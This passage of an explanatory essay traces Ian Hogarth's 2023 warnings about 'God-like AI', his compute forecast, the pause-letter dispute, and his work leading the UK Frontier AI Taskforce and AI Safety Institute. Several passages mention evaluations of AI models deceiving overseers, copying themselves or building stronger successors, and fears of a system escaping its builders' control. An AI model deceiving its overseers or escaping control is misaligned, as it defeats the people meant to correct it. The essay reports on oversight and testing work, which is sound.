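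The comparison with Cern is useful for ownership and funding, but less so for secrecy. Cern publishes its results, and governments don't expect those results to give them a military advantage. The Island would have to guard what it learned, and in 2018 Hogarth had warned that secrecy about AI could create a Cold War dynamic. The Island's safety test is also extremely demanding. If alignment is as far from a solution as he said, nobody could prove a system safe, and the Island would amount to a ban on selling God-like AI until someone could, which he may well have been content with.

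His other suggestions needed less international agreement. He asked politicians to hold hearings and question the heads of AI companies under oath about when they expected to build AGI, what security problems they had found in testing, and how confident they were of achieving alignment. Independent experts would cross-examine the executives. He urged laboratory employees to put the same questions to their bosses. He also wanted the companies to coordinate more closely or even merge, pointing out that OpenAI had already said in its charter that it was willing to help a competitor. A merger would end the race between the companies involved, but it would also leave fewer people making the decisions, so it would be consistent with his complaint about democracy only if governments also took control.

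Hogarth expected the race to continue and thought it would probably take a catastrophic misuse of AI to wake up governments and the public. He was too pessimistic, at least about Britain, whose government gave him a job two months later.

### The forecast about compute

The most urgent proposal was to limit access to advanced hardware. The big labs were waiting for new chips, and Hogarth predicted that models trained in 2024 would use up to 100 times the compute of the largest existing ones. He concluded that governments had until the end of 2023 to take control.

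Training compute grew much more slowly than that. A hundred times the compute of GPT-4 would be about 2.1 × 10²⁷ operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, two of the largest models released in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ each, less than double GPT-4's total. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out in February 2025, but its training began in 2024, so it is fairer to include it. It was the first model Epoch AI put above 10²⁶, with an estimated total of 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 22 times GPT-4's. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still only slightly bigger than Grok-3's.

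These estimates are rough, because companies often keep the details secret. Where Epoch AI has to work backwards from a model's test scores, it is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is too small to explain the gap. Hogarth said "as much as", so a figure of 22 times is strictly consistent with his claim, but he used the higher number to argue that governments had only months to act. At the usual rate of fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years, and he allowed less than two.

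By late 2024 there were also reports that ever larger training runs were no longer improving models enough. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm those reports, though it argues that the race to scale up was not over. Meanwhile, companies had started to use much more compute while a model works out its answer, which figures for training compute don't include. Hogarth overestimated how quickly training runs would grow, but AI kept improving quickly.

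### The objections he took up

Hogarth knew that many people in the field disagreed with him. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the fear of extinction was misplaced. Others thought it distracted from harm that AI was already doing, and this dispute had just intensified over an open letter that Hogarth had signed.

The Future of Life Institute published the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It has collected more than 31,000 signatures.

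Some of the researchers whose work the letter cited were angry about it. A footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, the four argued that the harms come from people and companies that deploy automated systems, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative working conditions. Several of the letter's signatures were also fake, including one in LeCun's name, according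 to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

Hogarth argued that society should tackle present and future harms together. He described two paths to disaster, one that was already hurting particular groups of people and one that could quickly affect all life on Earth. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of neglecting present harms, and his proposals partly support it. Drug-style trials would apply to ordinary AI products, and hearings under oath could expose a biased system as easily as a dangerous one. But politicians have limited time, and most of the essay is about God-like AI. DAIR also objected to the idea that the technology itself is the threat. Hogarth agreed that companies were to blame for their choices, but he still believed, as DAIR did not, that a system could escape its builders' control.

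Hogarth also took the possible benefits of AI seriously. His younger sister Rosemary, a doctor, learned in 2012 that she had an incurable brain tumour, and the family hoped desperately for a new treatment before she died in 2015. He wrote that he understood why people want to believe a superhuman intelligence could cure cancer, but he still thought the risks of developing AI without proper governance were too high.

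### His own investments

Hogarth included himself among the people responsible, because he had backed so many AI start-ups. He announced that he would stop investing in companies that contributed to the race, but would continue to fund start-ups working on alignment and safety or building AI with narrow uses.

He said he had grappled with the question of Anthropic, in which he was a small shareholder. He credited the company with having a large share of its staff working on alignment, but concluded that it was "locked in the same race" as DeepMind and OpenAI. His new rule covered only future investments, so he could keep his shares and still stood to profit if Anthropic did well in a race he wanted to stop. But he disclosed the stake and called for Anthropic to become part of a Cern-like organisation, which would probably have cost him money. Readers can fairly object that he kept the shares,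 but it is hard to argue that he wrote the essay to raise their value. He gave up holdings of this kind only after he entered government.

### May 2023

Hogarth repeated his warning the following month in an interview with Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet. The introduction to the interview, *God-Like AI Is Closer Than You Think. Aaron Meets Ian Hogarth*, presents him as gravely concerned about a machine that can increase its own intelligence, a danger that political elites had so far ignored. It also gives more prominence to an old theme of his, that AI could automate millions of jobs.

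At the end of May he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatory list describes him as co-author of State of AI. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three companies Hogarth had named in his essay, also signed. The statement did not call for anyone to stop building AI, so they could sign it without slowing their work.

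## What did he do in government in 2023, and how did observers read his change?

On 18 June 2023, the British government announced that Hogarth would chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose AI systems trained on enormous amounts of data. The Taskforce had an initial budget of £100 million, and Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines, and promised Hogarth similar freedom to make decisions quickly.

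The Taskforce was supposed to carry out safety research before a global summit that autumn, but also to build British expertise in foundation models and help the country benefit from them. Officials presented Hogarth as an entrepreneur and co-author of the State of AI Report. They did not mention "AI Nationalism" or his *Financial Times* article, published two months earlier.

Hogarth took no salary and kept his job at Plural, the venture capital fund he had co-founded. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. This was stricter than the rule he had set himself in April, which applied only to new investments and still let him back alignment start-ups. The government had good reason to include safety companies, since the Taskforce might hire or recommend them.

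### Building a research team

Hogarth said his main aim was "state capacity", by which he meant the government employing enough experts to judge the most advanced AI for itself. He explained why on 12 September in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which published it as *Large language models* (2023). Private companies were both building the leading models and testing them for danger. OpenAI, for example, had written its own account of the safety tests on GPT-4. Hogarth thought the company had made an earnest effort, but he did not want the public to depend on companies "marking their own homework".

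When Hogarth arrived, the technology department employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), Nitarshan Rajkumar, the Cambridge PhD student who had helped with the 2022 State of AI Report. Hogarth's group renamed itself the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and described its recruitment in a first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director while keeping his university post, and David Krueger, an alignment researcher at Cambridge, helped to plan the research.

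Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 in June to 50 in early September, 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024. This is a flattering measure, because a few senior recruits can raise it a lot. It also does not show how much time the researchers gave to the government or what they produced. The headcount is more informative. Hogarth told the Lords that he had ten people with real frontier expertise, and by February 2024 there were 23 technical researchers.

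Hogarth's accounts of how hard it was to recruit for the Taskforce don't quite agree. In an interview published on 7 September, he told TIME that neither his budget nor competition from big technology companies had been a barrier. Five days later he told the Lords that hiring was "a real challenge", because companies offered people ten times as much to stay. In October he called it the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced. The later accounts are easier to believe, and he may have wanted to encourage applicants when he spoke to TIME.

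The advisory board combined AI researchers with senior security officials. Its members included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Matt Clifford, the investor who had praised "AI Nationalism" in 2018, was vice-chair. Hogarth presented only one member, the family doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, as offering a view from outside AI and security.

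The Taskforce also relied on outside organisations and had 11 partners by the end of October. ARC Evals, which had run the TaskRabbit test on GPT-4, worked on the risks of models slightly more capable than existing ones. Trail of Bits, a security company, studied cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for signs that models might deceive the people overseeing them.

### Access to the models and the Bletchley Park summit

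None of this would be much use unless companies let the researchers examine their models. In June, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" for safety research. Two months later, Hogarth would not tell TIME what access the Taskforce had, if any. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its second progress report, on 30 October, that it was still working with the companies to secure access.

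The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Hogarth's team opened it with ten-minute demonstrations of four kinds of risk: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control, and unpredictable progress. Hogarth (2024) called the summit a major success in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that AI poses significant risks, and commissioned an international scientific report under Bengio. Nine companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. Perrigo (2023) was more reserved in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noting that Sunak had given few details about early access.

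A week before the summit, Sunak had announced that the Taskforce would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. By February 2024 the institute had begun to test companies' models before release, so the June promise took more than seven months to produce results.

This was still far less than the legal limits on God-like AI and advanced hardware that Hogarth had asked for in April. His team could discover that a model was dangerous but could not stop a company from releasing it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute still had no regulatory power, and that companies did not tell its researchers how they trained their top models.

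### What happened to the call to slow down?

Hogarth changed his public emphasis soon after he took office. He told TIME that the Taskforce would put near-term risks first. He said companies were investing heavily in AI that writes software, which could also help people carry out cyberattacks, and that AI might make dangerous pathogens easier to design and produce. Both risks come from people misusing AI, whereas in April he had mainly feared a system that escaped human control.

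Hogarth used "near-term" to mean harm that the next few models might make possible, not the discrimination or exploitative working conditions that critics of the pause letter wanted governments to deal with. So his focus had moved away from superintelligence, but not very far towards those critics' concerns. Near-term risks in this sense could still be large, since a pathogen designed with the help of AI could kill a great many people.

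He was still about as worried about the pace of progress. When the Lords asked whether large language models were overhyped or underhyped, he said underhyped. He told them that companies and countries were racing to build very powerful systems, and repeated his April figures on the growth of investment and compute. But his forecast became more cautious. He had predicted a hundredfold increase by the end of 2024, and now suggested an increase of up to a millionfold over ten years. That is about fourfold a year, which is much closer to the rate Epoch AI has measured.

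But in the TIME interview, his evidence to the Lords and his progress reports, he did not ask the companies to slow down. He came closest when he discussed open models, which anyone can download and adapt. He told the Lords that openness might "speed up the whole system even more" when capabilities were already ahead of safety. In April he had used gain-of-function research as a model for strict limits on God-like AI, but now he used it to make the milder point that some research should not be completely open.

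He also criticised closed models. He said that outsiders could not tell what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, and that a company with the best model could stay ahead by attracting the most customers and money. He reminded the committee that he had once sued Ticketmaster and had "real scar tissue around monopolies". He told the Lords he was very excited about the benefits of machine learning, and described the choice between risks and opportunities as one of "sequencing", with the most urgent security problems first.

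Hogarth's work in government still covered loss of control. It was the subject of one of the four demonstrations at Bletchley, and he hoped the demonstrations would show the need for coordinated action before companies built more capable systems. His February 2024 plans included tests of whether models could copy themselves, deceive people or create more powerful models. He had feared this last kind of self-improvement in April 2023, but he now described it as something to measure and no longer used the term "God-like AI".

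He kept most of his diagnosis but dropped his most drastic remedy, at least in public. He did not explain why. He was now speaking for a government whose policy paper on AI regulation, published that March, was called "A pro-innovation approach", and he needed companies to hand over their models voluntarily. Demanding that the companies stop work would have made his relationships with them and with the government difficult. He may also have decided that testing was the most useful thing he could achieve quickly. He told the Lords that he had learned from start-ups that "focus matters".

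### Supporters

People who feared that AI could cause human extinction had good reason to welcome Hogarth's appointment, and some, including Christiano and Krueger, joined his Frontier AI Taskforce. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the May statement on extinction, became a partner. A reader reposted the Taskforce's first progress report on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI catastrophe. After visiting the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth wrote that researchers there had been urging others to join and "fighting for us in private". This is his own account, in a document meant partly to attract recruits, but his hires make it plausible.

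Someone who agreed with Hogarth's April essay could still have objected that he had given up its main demand. The obvious reply is that governments could not enforce a slowdown sensibly until they had people who understood the models, and in June 2023 the British technology department had only one such person.

Some of the institute's supporters did not share Hogarth's fears. Yann LeCun, who thought worries about extinction were misplaced, hoped the institute would bring hard data to a field "rife with wild speculations". Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who both headed AI companies, also praised it. Hogarth selected these comments for his own progress report. They were about the institute and its tests, and don't show that LeCun had come to agree with him or that Altman and Hassabis wanted to develop AI more slowly.

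### Critics of the government's priorities

Some critics thought the government had fallen for a fringe belief. spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) blamed "tech-bro advisers" for persuading ministers to take apocalyptic warnings seriously, and declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It linked the warnings to several small movements that the philosopher Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru group under the acronym TESCREAL. These movements include transhumanism, which aims to enhance humans through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

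This was a complaint about Sunak's policy more than about Hogarth. The concern was also hard to call fringe, since the heads of the three leading companies had signed the May statement on extinction. Their signatures do not prove that the danger is real, but a government could reasonably look into it. Much of the Taskforce's early work, such as studying cyberattacks, made sense even if no one ever built a superintelligence.

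The campaign group The Citizens argued in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) that large technology companies gained from talk of a distant apocalypse, because it drew attention away from their present failings and helped them keep out competitors. The group also objected to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) brought these findings to a wider audience.

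Most of the findings concerned Hogarth's colleagues. Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Clifford's company. Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders connected with effective altruism. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and the technology department did not answer when asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

The case against Christiano is the strongest because he advised the Taskforce while it was working with ARC Evals, part of the organisation he had co-founded. The campaigners mentioned this only briefly. Very few people in 2023 knew how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so some overlap was hard to avoid. That made it more important for the government to explain how it would handle the overlap, but the department said only that its normal rules on conflicts of interest applied. Krueger's grants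 from effective altruists, by contrast, may help explain why he worked on alignment, but they did not give him a stake in any AI company.

Others thought the focus on catastrophe came at the expense of people AI was already harming. In a criticism of the wider debate, the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argued that concern about existential risk had often distracted governments from passing new policies and enforcing existing laws against companies. Baroness Harding put a similar point to Hogarth directly at the Lords hearing. She noted that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that he seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. Witnesses that afternoon had already drawn a comparison with Britain's inquiry into fertility treatment, which the philosopher Mary Warnock had led.

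Hogarth asked for patience, since he had been in the job for only 11 weeks, and pointed to Stokes-Lampard. He also argued that national security affects ordinary life, saying the WannaCry cyberattack had disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and cost £90 million. This is a good argument for working on cyberattacks, but it does not answer Harding's point about who should decide which risks matter. In October he recruited Rumman Chowdhury to help fill the gap in expertise on the social harms of AI. By February she had stepped back and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, had arrived to lead the institute's work on the effects of AI on society, but the summit was already over.

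Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the same hearing that he felt "a little annoyed" when Hogarth spoke of a lack of expertise in government, because Lawrence had been advising it for seven years. He supported the general approach, but thought £100 million was getting too much attention compared with the roughly £7 billion that Britain's public research funder spent every year. Hogarth had been counting full-time staff in one department, and an outside adviser cannot test a model every day. But Lawrence was right that Hogarth's story of starting almost from nothing left out a lot of earlier public work.

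Sunak also had defenders. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, acknowledged complaints about a "doom-laden focus" and a narrow guest list, but credited the prime minister with trying to lead. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* judged that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety.

### His investments

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, asked Hogarth how he was managing his conflicts of interest, particularly with his business, which was still investing in new technology. Hogarth said he and Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, had gone through every investment he had made and agreed which ones to sell. He called this "reasonably expensive" and saw "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares to take an unpaid job.

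This is a good answer to the suspicion that he took the job to make money from his AI holdings. The Star later reported that he had been an early backer of Anthropic and had sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. But he addressed only the investments he had already made, and did not explain what would happen when Plural considered new ones. The terms also covered only AI companies building foundation models or safety tools for them.

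Stowell urged the government to publish the details, to protect Hogarth as much as anyone else. He welcomed the idea but wanted to wait until the sales were complete, so in September the public still could not check many of the details. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has since published a list, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*.

None of these observers compared Hogarth's positions in 2018 and 2023. TIME noted the difference between his April essay and his priorities in office, but did not mention "AI Nationalism". Most of the others were arguing about Sunak's policy and had little reason to ask how the Taskforce's chair had formed his opinions.

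In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) to reflect its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", as SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security* reported. Hogarth remained chair. His term was due to end on 9 December 2025, but AISI's website still listed him as chair in June 2026. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* announced a new vice-chair but did not name the chair.
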